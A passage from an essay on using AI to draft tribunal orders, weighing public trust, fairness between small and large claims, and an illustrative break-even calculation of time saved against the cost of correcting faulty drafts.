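In the survey by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, even minimal human review was enough for most people to consider an algorithm's decisions as fair as a human's. Public confidence therefore need not be an obstacle to machine drafting.

Confidence won that way could disappear after one scandal. In Legal Futures' *AI users in justice system should be under duty to act responsibly*, Stephanie Needleman of the law reform charity JUSTICE warns of people losing trust in the law "through more scandals like Horizon". For years, courts accepted false shortfalls reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and wrongly convicted hundreds of people who ran local branches.

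Delay also damages confidence in tribunals, so refusing to use AI does not protect that confidence. A claimant who waits until 2029 may not think better of the system just because a human drafted every order. The relevant question is whether tribunals lose more trust through delay than they would through AI errors, and the survey did not test this.

### Second-class justice

People who favour a larger role for AI usually propose starting with small claims. Lord Briggs suggests that people might accept AI decisions in claims below a certain value, according to Wiggin's *AI and justice from a tsunami of claims to robot judges*, though he regards this as a question for democratic debate. If tribunals applied the same threshold to drafting, only people with larger claims would get orders drafted by a judge rather than by AI.

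Vos answers that people will prefer machines for small disputes once they see how much faster and cheaper they are. Some will, and a shopper arguing over a £40 refund may well want an answer today. But a benefit of £60 a week, or £3,120 a year, may decide whether someone can pay the rent, even though it is trivial beside the £15 million at stake in Evans.

A better reply is to choose which orders a machine drafts by how much judgment they need, regardless of the sum in dispute. A machine can draft an agreed timetable in a £15 million tax appeal but should not draft a contested finding that a benefits claimant lied. Rich and poor would then get the same treatment for the same kind of order. The objection would remain if drafts in poorer parties' cases got less checking, which is a real danger in a tribunal with thousands of benefits appeals and few lawyers to complain.

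### A break-even example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an order takes 30 minutes to write by hand, or 12 minutes with a machine draft and full checking. The saving is 18 minutes an order, or 30 hours per 100 orders. If it takes 10 hours to put a faulty order right, three extra faulty orders per 100 use up the whole saving. In general:

break-even rate = time saved per order ÷ time to correct a faulty order

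The break-even rate here is 18 ÷ 600, or 3 percent. If the tool saved only a quarter of the time, as in the default judgment experiment, it would save 7.5 minutes and the break-even rate would be 1.25 percent.

Only *extra* faults count, because judges make mistakes by hand too. Suppose one handwritten order in 100 is faulty:

| Drafts per 100 with a serious error | Share that reviewers catch | Faulty orders that go out | Extra faults | Hours saved per 100 orders |
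|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 4 | −10 |

The software can therefore save or waste time, depending on how well people check its drafts. Rushing the checks makes the savings look larger at first. A judge who spends 5 minutes on each draft instead of 12 appears to save almost 42 hours per 100 orders, but that figure leaves out the time spent on faulty orders that come back.

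The time needed to fix a mistake varies even more than the catch rate. A wrong date in an agreed timetable might take half an hour to fix, so only 60 or more extra faults per 100 orders would cancel the time saved. Wrongly striking out an appeal might take 40 hours to put right, and then fewer than one extra fault per 100 orders would cancel the saving. This is a strong reason to start with orders that are easy to correct. These figures don't count the time of the appellant, who may wait months to get her case back.

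Finally, running the system takes staff time. If training, record-keeping and tests with planted errors take 600 hours a year, a tribunal that saves 18 minutes an order needs to issue 2,000 orders a year to recover those hours. If AI drafting also leads to one extra faulty order per 100, it needs to issue 3,000. A large benefits tribunal could easily reach that number, but a small specialist one would probably do better to share a system or keep its templates.
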